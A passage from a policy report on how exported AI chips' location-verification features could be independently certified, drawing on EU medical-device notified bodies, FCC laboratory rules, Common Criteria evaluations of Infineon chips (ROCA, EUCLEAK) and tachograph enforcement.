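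On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules. Certificates would no longer expire, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead. Where justified, surveillance audits could happen every two years instead of every year, and notified bodies would review fewer technical files, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026). A manufacturer and its notified body could agree in advance which changes need no prior notification, as RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* explains. A similar arrangement could suit firmware updates for AI chips.

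The EU has set maximum times for the main steps of an assessment. I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists 30 days for the application and contract, 120 for the quality-system audit, 90 for the technical documents and 20 for the decision. If the steps run one after another, the limits add up to 260 days, about eight and a half months. In an assessment that takes 18 months, the notified body's 42% share of the time is about seven and a half months. So the limits may help manufacturers whose assessors are unusually slow but make little difference in a typical case, at least if the clock stops while the manufacturer has the file.

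On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform and kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a financial interest, since they would lose work, but the Gujarat results give some reason to worry about reducing checks while manufacturers still choose and pay their assessors. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

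### Laboratories with ties to foreign governments

A laboratory can be independent of manufacturers and still be controlled by a government. According to Radio World's *FCC adopts new rule to protect comms sector from foreign adversaries*, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment for sale, used to select laboratories and certification bodies mainly for technical competence. In May 2025 the FCC barred those owned, controlled or directed by foreign adversary governments or by companies on several US security lists. A stake of 10% or more counts as ownership or control, and laboratories must report stakes of 5% or more.

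By April 2026 the FCC had stopped recognising 23 laboratories under the rule, according to its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026). They include TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo) and UL-CCIC, joint ventures between well-known Western testing companies and a Chinese state inspection group. So a laboratory with a European parent company isn't necessarily acceptable to the FCC.

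The FCC is concerned that a hostile government could exploit laboratories' early access to confidential information about new products. For an AI chip with a location feature, the most sensitive information would be the laboratory's own findings. A smuggler who obtained a report on how its engineers extracted a private key could use it to fake the chip's replies. The laboratory could also find a weakness, certify the chip anyway and explain how to exploit it to a government that wanted the feature to fail.

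A country that imports the chips might have the opposite worry, that an American laboratory had overlooked a hidden way to switch them off, perhaps at the US government's request. The FCC considers it an advantage that US law can compel American laboratories to answer its questions, but that legal power could give a foreign buyer a reason not to trust those laboratories.

Ownership rules deal with only part of this problem, because a privately owned laboratory must also obey the government where it operates. The FCC (2025) therefore asked for comments on barring entities subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. In April 2026 it proposed ending recognition of laboratories in countries without a suitable reciprocal agreement with the United States. That could be disruptive, because laboratories in the United States and countries with mutual recognition agreements tested only about 16%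 of the devices that received FCC identifiers in 2024. For now, the FCC offers faster reviews of some new technologies when a company uses a laboratory in the United States or a partner country.

The EU's 2008 template requires notified bodies to be independent of the manufacturer, but has no comparable rule on independence from foreign governments. A law on AI chips could require the bodies to disclose their owners, joint ventures and main sources of income. It could also require two laboratories, one acceptable to the exporting country and one to the importing country, to examine the same chip and firmware. Either laboratory could refuse approval, which would make it harder for one government to hide a defect. But two laboratories would then know the chip's secrets, and governments could use refusals as leverage in unrelated disputes.

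Some countries might accept a European notified body as a compromise, but the EU has interests of its own. European companies buy AI chips, and some European governments cooperate with US export controls. China in particular might have little reason to accept a European assessment of a feature designed to keep chips out of China.

### Who would assess the chips, and who would pay

If the manufacturer chose the assessor of a chip's location feature, it could favour a laboratory that didn't attack the key very hard. The buyer, who may want the feature to fail, would have little reason to object.

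A public authority could instead assign an assessor at random from those it considered competent. The manufacturer could object to a particular assessor for a stated reason, such as a dispute over confidential information, but couldn't keep objecting until it got the one it wanted. This would be a clear departure from current EU practice. In the United States, the Commerce Department could do it under its own export rules.

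A levy on chip sales could pay for the assessments. Suppose an assessment costs $3 million, a second laboratory repeats it for the same price, and the company sells 500,000 chips of that design. The levy would be $12 per chip, or 0.04% of an assumed price of $30,000. The laboratories' fee would have to be high enough for them to do the work properly, unlike the going rate in Gujarat, and it should not depend on the result. Governments could also fund the assessments, but laboratories would then depend on annual budgets, and a government that wanted the feature approved could pressure them.

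Finding enough assessors may be harder than funding them. Suppose six companies each release two chip designs a year, and a specialist team can assess three designs a year. Four teams could assess every design once, and another four could repeat every assessment. Few organisations would invest in expensive equipment and staff for so little work unless the authority guaranteed them several years of assignments.

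With so few assessors, random assignment would not remove every conflict of interest. A laboratory might hope for private work from Nvidia, or its engineers might want jobs there. The authority could ban laboratories from taking private contracts with chip designers for a few years before and after an assessment. But a strict ban would exclude some of the laboratories that know the chips best, so the authority might have to accept past work for a designer and ban only current work.

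A single public laboratory would not have to compete for clients, and could build expertise that private bodies might struggle to keep. Someone would still need to check its work. The authority could have another laboratory repeat assessments, and could occasionally submit firmware with a known flaw to see whether the assessors find it. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar theoretical proposal, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. Such tests would have been useful in supervising medical-device bodies, and they are easier with firmware than with implants because the authority can plant a flaw without manufacturing anything.

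The authority would also need assessors ready before certification became compulsory. The EU made medical-device bodies requalify while they were supposed to reassess thousands of products, and it may repeat the mistake with cybersecurity, where notified bodies are still lacking. Delay would be a particular problem for AI chips because the leading designers release a new generation about every year. An assessment that took 18 months, as many do for medical devices, could finish after the chip's successor was on sale. The first assessors would therefore probably have to come from laboratories that already test smartcards and other security chips. In that market, too, the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory.

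## Certified security chips and the flaws evaluators missed

Laboratories have been attacking smartcards and other security chips for about 25 years under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Their record is the closest evidence on whether an outside assessor can judge how well a chip protects its private key. They missed two serious flaws in certified chips from the German company Infineon. There is no sign that Infineon hid anything from its evaluators, as PIP did when it hid its gel from TÜV.

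### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A protection profile is a template for one type of product, such as bank cards. It lists the threats the product faces and the security functions it needs. The manufacturer of a particular product writes a security target, which usually follows a protection profile. The security target also specifies which parts evaluators will examine and the conditions in which people are supposed to use them.

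The manufacturer then hires an accredited laboratory. The laboratory's engineers read the design documents, check how the manufacturer develops and builds the product, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests, and attack samples of the product. For security chips, they also see the source code. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate with a public report. ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) classes both the laboratory and the certification body as conformity assessment bodies, though only the latter issues certificates.

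Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, certified a family of Infineon security chips in this way (BSI, 2017). The chips met a protection profile for security chips and reached evaluation assurance level (EAL) 6 out of 7. An EAL is a package of requirements for documents, development and testing. The AVA_VAN level, from 1 to 5, is a better guide to tamper resistance because it reflects how strong an attacker the laboratory imitated.

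A manufacturer can make an evaluation easier by narrowing its scope. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of Common Criteria certificates, describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. The maker of an AI chip could similarly assume that the chip's owner is honest. To prevent this, a law that relied on Common Criteria would have to prescribe a protection profile that names the owner as an attacker.

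### How laboratories score an attack

A laboratory decides whether a product reaches an AVA_VAN level by scoring each attack that works. An attack scores more if it takes longer or needs greater expertise, confidential design information, more samples or more specialised equipment. For smartcards, laboratories score developing the attack and repeating it on another card separately, then add the two scores. A card passes only if every successful attack scores at least the minimum for that level.

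| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product must resist | Minimum score for smartcards | Level in the EU scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | 16 | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | 21 | High |
| 4 | Moderate | 25 | High |
| 5 | High | 31 | High |

Adding the score for developing an attack to the score for repeating it makes less sense for AI chips. An attack could reach 31 points mainly because experts needed months to develop it, even if they could then repeat it in an afternoon. A smuggler with 5,000 chips would care mostly about how long each repeat takes. A protection profile for AI chips could set a separate minimum score for repeating an attack.

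### The EU scheme and who issues its certificates

European countries used to issue Common Criteria certificates through national schemes and recognise each other's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) replaced these schemes with a single EU one, EUCC. An accredited private body can issue certificates at the "substantial" level. At the "high" level, the national cybersecurity authority issues the certificate, approves another body's decision to issue it, or delegates the task. Laboratories need separate authorisation for work at that level.

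AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5 are normally available only for product types that have detailed testing rules, such as smartcards and similar devices. AI accelerators aren't one of these types, but a security block inside one might qualify.

A private notified body could not issue the strongest certificates on its own authority. It could rely on a certificate from a state agency, or its parent company could run the testing laboratory. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, says that EUCC bodies appear in the same Commission database as notified bodies, but they need a separate designation.

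EUCC began operating on 27 February 2025. About six weeks later, the French agency ANSSI issued the first two certificates, one for a tachograph card, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. The transition from the older European arrangement ended in January 2026. A 2026 version of ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* lists 74 certificates, including some for signature cards, travel documents and Infineon security chips. A private body in Spain has issued one certificate at the "substantial" level. ENISA has also invited companies to join pilot evaluations that combine EUCC with the Cyber Resilience Act.

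Experienced evaluators are moving to the new scheme, EUCC. For example, atsec, which completed more than 238 evaluations under three national schemes, has started several EUCC projects. But capacity may be a concern, since the programme of ENISA's 2026 certification conference included a session on bottlenecks, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA conference in Cyprus to focus on EU cybersecurity certification*.

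### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

In January 2017, researchers from Masaryk University and two partner organisations found that many Infineon chips generated weak keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An attacker could calculate a private key from the matching public key without touching the chip. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) explain in *ROCA* that the flaw was in a software library and had been present in certified chips, some at EAL 5 or above, since at least 2012.

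BSI had certified the key-generation function as part of that library. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. The researchers, who had less to work with than the evaluators, noticed the problem by studying large numbers of keys that smartcards had produced, without taking apart the chip or its software. A laboratory could have collected the same keys cheaply, although exploiting the weakness took new mathematical work.

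Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Estonia's information system authority, RIA, reported at least a billion affected chips in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Janovsky and colleagues linked the flaw to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Certificates often refer to each other because one certified product contains another, as when a passport uses a certified chip.

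Estonia had about 800,000 flawed identity cards. In June 2017, all member states had received an incident report from an Austrian health-service provider, but it named two other products and a company that used Infineon's chips, not Infineon itself. According to Janovsky and colleagues, this left Estonia unaware that its cards contained the same library. The researchers who found the flaw told the Estonian authorities on 30 August, according to RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). New cards would have needed new certification and taken at least a year, according to the Estonian technology company Cybernetica. Estonia instead updated the existing cards, which could use another type of key that the flaw didn't affect.

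Infineon wrote a corrected function with help from the researchers and BSI, and submitted it for certification. Some older approvals stayed in force. The European Commission's list of approved signature devices still includes an affected card, with an expiry date in May 2027 and a warning about key sizes. It is often hard to learn why a certificate ended early, because certification bodies don't have to publish the reason. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and could link only two of them to a publicly known vulnerability.

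### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, published a flaw in how Infineon's library handled a different signature method, ECDSA. Someone with suitable equipment and a few minutes of physical access to a chip could extract its private key. Roche (2024) estimates in *EUCLEAK* that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Chips with the flawed code had passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5.

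These 80 searches were not independent of one another. Roche's tables cover 77 certificates for 19 chip models, an average of about four each. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations and may concentrate on what has changed. Even so, evaluators had many chances over 14 years to question the old code.

Roche demonstrated the attack on an older smartcard from Feitian and on the YubiKey 5, a widely used login key. Every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 is vulnerable. He also found strong evidence of the flaw in Infineon's trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that store keys and help computers start securely. He suspects the flaw affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own library. Infineon neither clearly confirmed nor denied this. He did not estimate how many devices are affected. Some card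 makers write their own libraries, and German identity cards were not vulnerable, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

Roche told Infineon, BSI and ANSSI about the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that BSI later issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software and was still analysing other products. The sec-certs database shows a new EUCC certificate from December 2025 for another chip family in Roche's tables. But most chips already in use can't receive a new library, so they will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

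### What evaluators probably catch

Evaluators also find flaws before chips go on sale, but there is no public count of them because manufacturers normally fix them before certification and laboratories keep their reports confidential. Evaluators have clear advantages over outsiders, such as access to source code. When Infineon offered Roche a patched TPM to examine, he declined because he could hardly confirm the fix without the source code, and left the job to the evaluation laboratory.

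Janovsky and colleagues compared 5,356 certificates with a US database of publicly known vulnerabilities and found at least one match for 362 of them, or about 7%. Products with higher AVA_VAN levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.34), but not many fewer of them (−0.08). This comparison left out smartcards, whose makers rarely use the database. It also included no uncertified products, although the common types of weakness resembled those in open-source software. Higher levels may also go to simpler products or more careful companies, so the evaluation itself may not explain the lower severity.

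Evaluation probably does make attacks slower and more expensive. Roche, a specialist, spent two years on EUCLEAK, with long breaks. His equipment cost about €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope that he thinks he could have done without. He advises people to keep using a vulnerable device instead of switching to one without a secure element. This makes sense for a login key, because its owner wants to keep attackers away from it.

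An AI chip's owner could hand it to an attacker for as long as necessary. Even with the expensive oscilloscope, Roche's setup cost less than two AI chips at the assumed price of $30,000 each, and an attacker could reuse it on every chip the owner had. ROCA needed no special equipment, but the calculation cost $20,000 to $40,000 for each key of a common size. A smuggler would hardly pay that to hide one chip. Within weeks, CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reported a method that could speed up the attack more than tenfold in some cases. Paying a tenth as much to hide a $30,000 chip might be worthwhile.

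### Why an AI accelerator is harder to evaluate

| | Smartcard chip | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small, with few functions | 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 |
| Firmware | Usually no updates to the cryptographic library after sale | Regular updates |
| Physical access | Often a thief with one card for a limited time, sometimes a dishonest cardholder | Possibly a dishonest owner with thousands of chips for years |
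| Release cycle | One family can stay in use and under certification for a decade | A new generation about every year |

Makers of security chips keep them simple partly so that evaluators can examine them thoroughly. Roche notes that certification delays also leave these companies selling technology that may look outdated. Nvidia could not accept that for an AI accelerator, because buyers pay for speed.

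A Common Criteria evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues. That cost would matter little if spread over hundreds of thousands of chips, but evaluating a whole accelerator could take longer than the year it spends as the newest model. The evaluators would also have to look for ways to reach the key through the memory, debugging ports and a large amount of firmware. Researchers with physical access to the machines have already broken the attestation of commercial trusted execution environments.

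### Patches and recertification

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product, so a security patch may make a chip safer but leave it without a valid certificate. A chip that never changes can also become less secure as attacks improve, which the industry association Eurosmart (2022) calls "security erosion". EUCC addresses both problems by letting a manufacturer request a new assessment of an unchanged product or have a laboratory examine the effect of a change.

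Some patches can go out faster if the original evaluation covered the manufacturer's process for making and installing them. The European Commission's 2024 text distinguishes three cases:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluation boundary, the manufacturer reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body can issue a new version of the certificate.
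- If it fixes a critical vulnerability, the manufacturer can release it immediately while the laboratory evaluates it.

Other major changes need an ordinary evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the rules on changes and on certifying a series of related products.

An AI chip's firmware updates often improve speed or fix faults unrelated to a governance feature. If the certification covered just a small security block, most of these updates would need only a report, whereas certifying the whole chip would require the laboratory to consider almost every one.

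The fast route for critical vulnerabilities is useful, but it lets owners install firmware no evaluator has seen. Evaluators would also need to judge the fixes with a dishonest owner in mind. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to certified products with known vulnerabilities. In one case, the manufacturer left a vulnerable function in the product and revised the user guide to make sure it stayed switched off. An AI chip owner who wanted to defeat the chip's location check could switch such a function on.

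Owners may also refuse a patch that closes a loophole useful to them. A landmark server could reject replies from chips whose attestation reports show old firmware. But this would not help if the owner had already extracted the key, because a computer with the key could forge the firmware version too. The chip would then need a new key that could not be obtained using the old one.

### Whether a certified security block would be enough

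Evaluating only a small security block would probably be enough for the chip's part in location verification, but not for a usage meter or a licensing lock. The block would hold the private key and the signing code, and a laboratory could test it at AVA_VAN level 5. BSI set a precedent in 2019 when it certified a security block inside a Qualcomm phone processor. If a chip company kept the same block through several generations of accelerator, the laboratory would not have to start again every year.

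For location verification, the block only has to sign the landmark server's random numbers, but it should be on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the AI computation. If it were a separate chip on the circuit board, a smuggler could leave it in Kuala Lumpur to answer pings while running the accelerator in Shanghai, unless the accelerator could not work without it. The assessor would also have to test whether it could.

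A usage meter needs more than a secure signature, because a counter elsewhere in the accelerator could give the block the wrong number to sign. With a licensing lock, the block might correctly reject an expired licence, but the owner could interfere with the signal that is supposed to stop the computation. The evaluation would therefore have to cover the counters, the circuits that stop the chip, and their connections to the block.

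Ansari compares two designs that deal with this differently. One uses a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could harden it more easily than the whole AI chip, but a single successful attack would defeat it, and its effect on the chip's speed is unknown. The other design spreads up to 10,000 tiny blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but none would have a protective enclosure. A laboratory could examine one block closely, but would still have to check that the chip can't do useful work by bypassing the others.

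A product can also be insecure because it uses a sound block incorrectly. Janovsky and colleagues discuss a certified smartcard that leaked its key. Its certified cryptographic toolbox had a secure and a fast version of some functions, and the card probably used the fast version by mistake. An assessor would therefore need to check how the accelerator's firmware uses the block, and check again when that part of the firmware changes.

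If several chip companies bought the same block, one flaw could affect all their products, as ROCA did with products built on Infineon's library. Regulators could require each block to support a second signature method and a secure way to replace its keys. Both would have to be in the chip from the start, because a patch can't change a key burned into fuses at the factory.

If each chip generates its own private key, factory staff can't copy it, but the ROCA flaw affected keys that chips had generated themselves. The main identity key in Infineon's TPMs was not affected because the factory generated it with a slower method. An assessor can reduce the risk of weak keys by collecting public keys from thousands of finished chips and having outside mathematicians look for patterns.

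## Tachographs: certified recorders in the hands of owners who gain by cheating

Most lorries and buses in the EU must carry a tachograph, a device that records speed, distance and the driver's working hours. Drivers may normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A haulier that ignores these limits can undercut its competitors, because staff account for 30–40% of operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). The haulier also keeps the device for years and can tamper with it in private, so a tachograph is more like a location feature in an exported AI chip than a smartcard is.

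### Three certificates and a national approval

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires the manufacturer to obtain three certificates:

- A security certificate, from a certification body the Commission recognises, covers protection against tampering and rests on a Common Criteria evaluation.
- A functional certificate, from a national approval authority, covers whether the device does its job and copes with conditions such as electromagnetic interference.
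- An interoperability certificate, from a single laboratory under the Commission's authority, covers whether the device works with other makers' tachographs and cards.

The manufacturer submits all three to the approval authority of one member state. If the authority grants type approval, every other member state must accept the device. The vehicle unit (the box in the cab), the motion sensor on the gearbox and the smartcards each need separate approval.

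Public authorities, not notified bodies, grant type approval for tachographs, and the difference matters most after the device goes on sale. A member state may approve a tachograph only if it can check that production models match the approved type. It must withdraw the approval if the device shows a general defect in use that makes it unsuitable. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a notified body that issues a type-examination certificate doesn't assess production, and other authorities deal with defective products on the market.

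Manufacturers also have less room to shop around for a lenient authority. They can choose which member state to approach, but can't submit the same type to a second one. The national authority can't waive the security certificate, because another body issues it.

The manufacturer must tell the authority about any change to hardware or software before making it, and the authority decides whether the certificates need updating. The manufacturer must also test for new vulnerabilities at least every two years. The certification body then confirms that people with "publicly available knowledge" can't exploit known vulnerabilities. This is a modest standard, since it doesn't cover methods that a criminal group keeps secret.

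Notified bodies may still get a role, because the European Commission counts tachograph cards and some tachographs among the Cyber Resilience Act's critical products. But their assessment would cover cybersecurity, and a national authority would still have to approve the device for use in lorries.

### Who holds the keys

Governments control the chain of keys behind a tachograph's signatures. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, runs the root authority at the top. It certifies a key for each national authority, and the national authorities certify the keys in vehicle units and cards. When a driver inserts a card, the card and the vehicle unit check each other's certificates up to the root. An inspector who downloads the records can use the same chain of certificates to check that a genuine device signed them.

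Drivers, haulage companies, inspectors and workshops have different cards. The workshop card is the most useful to a cheat, because it lets a technician activate and calibrate a tachograph. Pairing a motion sensor with the vehicle unit also requires a secret key that is split between the workshop card and the vehicle unit, so a haulage company without a workshop card can't pair its own sensor. The card is valid for at most a year, and the authority must confirm that the workshop still qualifies before renewing it.

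In 2011 the Commission warned that the law provided no way to replace old encryption as code-breaking improved, and that nobody could trust records certified with a leaked key. The newer "smart" tachographs use stronger cryptography. Their technical rules, which EU Monitor reproduces, also limit how long a vehicle unit stays valid before the owner should replace it.

### Workshops, seals and roadside checks

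Only workshops, fitters and vehicle manufacturers that a member state has approved may install or repair a tachograph. The technician calibrates it to the vehicle, since the distance a lorry covers per turn of the wheel depends on its tyres. The technician then seals any connection that someone could tamper with, including the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox. A workshop must check at least every two years that the tachograph works, that the seals are intact and that nobody has attached a manipulation device.

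Someone repairing the lorry may break a seal if the repair requires it, but must leave a written explanation in the vehicle. An approved workshop must then check the tachograph and replace the seal within seven days.

This system depends on honest workshops. The Commission estimated that around 30% of the workshops for the older analogue devices had a history of fraud, and authorities tried to exclude these when they chose workshops for digital tachographs. Some hauliers also had their own workshops. Member states must now audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years and make unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops a year. The Dutch authorities sometimes sent the nearest inspector to have a calibration repeated straight after the workshop had finished it, which was a better check than reading the workshop's paperwork. The colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution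 readings in much the same way.

Seals were a weak point. The Commission found in 2011 that no European standard set a minimum strength for them, that some seals were easy to forge and that anyone could buy fakes online. Some people sealed devices that were exempt, to avoid fines from officers who didn't know the rules. The Joint Research Centre's guidelines now list what does and doesn't need a seal.

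Inspectors check tachograph records on the road and at company offices. Member states must examine at least 3% of the days that drivers work. In 2021 and 2022 officers stopped 3.56 million vehicles, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). If the fleet is still about six million vehicles, as it was in 2010, the average lorry or bus is stopped once every three or four years. But these checks covered 72.4 million working days, or about 20 per vehicle stopped, so a single stop can reveal offences from weeks earlier.

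Officers can also read a smart tachograph by radio as the lorry drives past. The message includes the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption, sensor faults and the dates of the last two calibrations. Officers use it to decide which lorries to stop. The law forbids automatic fines based on the message. Officers must delete it within three hours unless the data suggest manipulation or misuse.

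The 2014 regulation gave authorities many years to buy the readers, but legislators later moved the deadline to August 2024. The European Labour Authority's *inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* reports that officers in joint inspections used readers to preselect lorries for thorough checks. A reader in Slovenia helped identify a driver who had exceeded the daily limit, according to trans.info, a transport news site.

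### Positions from authenticated satellite signals

A smart tachograph records the lorry's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. The second version also records border crossings and places of loading and unloading. The positions help check the motion sensor. If the sensor indicates the lorry is parked while its satellite position keeps changing, the tachograph can record the conflict for an inspector to find.

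The check would be worth little if the haulier could fake the satellite signal, and the format of ordinary signals is public. The second version therefore uses an authentication service from Galileo, the EU's satellite system:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short code, which it calculates using a key that is still secret.
2. The tachograph stores the data and the code.
3. The satellite releases the key a little later.
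4. The tachograph confirms that the key is genuine and uses it to check the code.

A forger would need the key before its release. But someone could record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a short delay, so the device also needs an accurate clock and the comparison with the motion sensor.

The dates below come from the Commission's reports and from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026).

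| Date | Vehicles | Tachograph required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2006 | Newly registered | Digital |
| 15 June 2019 | Newly registered | Smart, version 1 |
| 21 August 2023 | Newly registered | Smart, version 2 |
| 31 December 2024 | Vehicles with analogue or older digital tachographs that operate in another member state | Smart, version 2 |
| 18 August 2025 | Vehicles with smart version 1 that operate in another member state | Smart, version 2 |
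| 1 July 2026 | Goods vehicles of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes on international trips | Smart, version 2 |

Galileo's authentication service was still in testing in August 2023, so a transitional rule let manufacturers supply tachographs built for the test phase. The service became operational in July 2025. By then, new lorries had carried approved devices for almost two years, although one of their main security features depended on the service. A chip that answers pings could likewise be approved before its landmark servers are ready.

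### How much cheating inspectors find

No official estimate shows what share of tachographs hauliers have manipulated. For 2007 and 2008, member states reported about 300,000 offences involving the equipment in nine million roadside checks, or 3%. British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their checks. The Commission assumed in its calculations that 2% of the fleet broke the tachograph rules.

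The British figure may reflect better enforcement rather than more cheating. The UK carried out most of its checks with 258 officers, compared with 3,500 in France and 5,937 in Germany, and a study for the Commission attributed the officers' success to good training and equipment. Better-trained officers may be better at picking out suspicious lorries and recognising manipulation.

Later figures have the same problem. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) classes 6% of roadside offences in 2021–22 as misuse or manipulation of the tachograph, up from 4% in the previous two years. Combining those shares with the total offences and vehicles checked gives:

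- 2019–20: 4% of 1.36 million offences is about 54,000, or 1.3 per 100 vehicles
- 2021–22: 6% of 1.53 million offences is about 92,000, or 2.6 per 100 vehicles.

The rate roughly doubled, but it counts offences, and one lorry can account for several. The category also mixes physical tampering with simpler misuse, such as driving with another person's card. National results vary widely. Misuse and manipulation made up 35% of roadside offences in the Netherlands and 39% in Malta, though Malta's figure means little because its officers stopped only 22 vehicles in two years.

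Officers don't choose vehicles at random either. Member states must give hauliers a risk rating based on past offences and use it to target checks. In some joint inspections, officers examined only lorries from countries whose own inspectors were present. One joint operation inspected 556 vehicles and recorded 272 checks with no infringement, according to the European Labour Authority. Given how officers select vehicles, this doesn't mean that about half of Europe's lorries break the rules.

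Even a long series of figures is hard to interpret. Belgium made 20,456 checks on lorries and buses in 2025, down from 29,190 in 2015, but found 75% more offences, 6,760 in total, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026). Offences per 100 checks rose from about 13 to 33. Drivers may have broken more rules, or inspectors may have become better at choosing whom to stop.

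It also isn't possible to tell whether smart tachographs have reduced manipulation. Only 2% of the vehicles checked in 2021–22 had one. Starting with the years 2027–28, a new reporting form will give the number of vehicles with each type of tachograph and the number of manipulation offences, but not which type each offence involved. Member states could get a much better estimate by sending a few thousand randomly chosen lorries to workshops for a full inspection.

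### What certification and inspection each contributed

In 2011, two European enforcement networks estimated that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, for instance when a driver used someone else's. They attributed about 30% of tachograph offences to devices that interfere with the motion sensor. Neither method requires breaking the vehicle unit's encryption. This suggests that certification made the records so hard to forge that most cheats used other methods, though the estimates would have missed any undetectable forgeries.

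A laboratory can establish that the vehicle unit protects its records, but the unit will also protect any false reading the sensor sends it. New specifications made interference with the sensor harder, but the Commission did not expect them to make it impossible, so someone had to examine tachographs in use. According to the Commission, manipulation devices are hard to see at the roadside because they are in hard-to-reach places, but a workshop can find them.

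Certification made those inspections more productive. The tachograph records suspicious events, such as impossible acceleration or a loss of power, and the haulier can't easily delete them. Without a reliable record, an inspector would have to catch the driver while he was cheating. But a haulier could ignore the recorded events for years if there were no inspections.

Catching a haulier doesn't always stop the cheating. trans.info reported that German police accused a Turkish haulier of manipulating a tachograph a few months after they flagged the company for an identical case. The lorry's systems registered it as stationary while it was moving, which also disabled its anti-lock brakes. The company denied this but paid a €30,000 deposit, and the lorry couldn't continue until the altered parts had been removed and repaired. In 2011, maximum fines for the most serious offences ranged from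 €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in countries such as Germany, so some hauliers may have treated them as a business expense.

Enforcement also needs people and equipment to read tachograph records, and certification can't make up for a shortage of either. Between 2019–20 and 2021–22, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and authorities' stock of equipment for reading them fell from about 13,000 units to 8,336. Romania reported 366 trained officers and no equipment.

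### A workshop for AI chips

Someone has to confirm which building an AI chip is in and enter it in the register of approved locations, just as someone has to calibrate a tachograph to its vehicle's tyres. The companies that install and repair AI servers could do this. An approved technician would record each chip on arrival and again after any repair or move, using a personal credential that expired every year. The operator of the landmark servers would reject chips that no approved technician had registered.

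Large cloud companies often have their own technicians, who would have the same conflict of interest as a haulier's own workshop. Banning them from this work could make repairs slow and expensive. A regulator could instead copy the Dutch method by choosing some registrations at random and sending an inspector shortly after each one to repeat the technician's work.

Tachographs are also easier to inspect because lorries can drive to a workshop. A chip may stay in one rack for its whole working life, so a technician would have to travel to it. If inspections took place every two years, a chip used for five years would be inspected only twice after installation.

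### A seal for AI chips

A seal could show that someone had opened a server, but data-centre staff have to open servers to replace failed parts. Tachograph law allows seven days to replace a broken seal, and a smuggler could empty the data centre in that time.

An electronic seal that immediately reported when someone opened the server's case would be better. The server could also erase the chip's private key at that moment, leaving a smuggler with a chip that could no longer prove its identity. But a false alarm would leave an honest owner with a chip that failed every location check until a technician registered it again. Laboratories would need to test how easily an attacker could bypass the seal and how often it gave false alarms.

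Location checks need less protection from seals than tachographs do, because a chip's owner can't make a signal arrive faster than physics allows, while a haulier can make the motion sensor report less movement than there was. The seal would mainly need to stop the owner from extracting the key. On a usage meter, it would also have to protect the counter.

### A roadside check for AI chips

Chips are easier to read remotely than lorries, because police have to wait for a lorry to pass, whereas a landmark server can ping a chip every day and keep the replies. The tachograph rule against automatic fines would also make sense for failed pings.

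The physical stop is harder to replace. European officers can stop a foreign lorry because it is on their roads, but American inspectors need permission to enter a data centre in Malaysia. Before shipping any chips, the exporter could make the buyer agree to visits at short notice, and the American and Malaysian governments could choose an inspection company that both trust. A buyer that later refused entry could lose repairs, updates and further deliveries. That threat would work best against a company that planned to keep buying.

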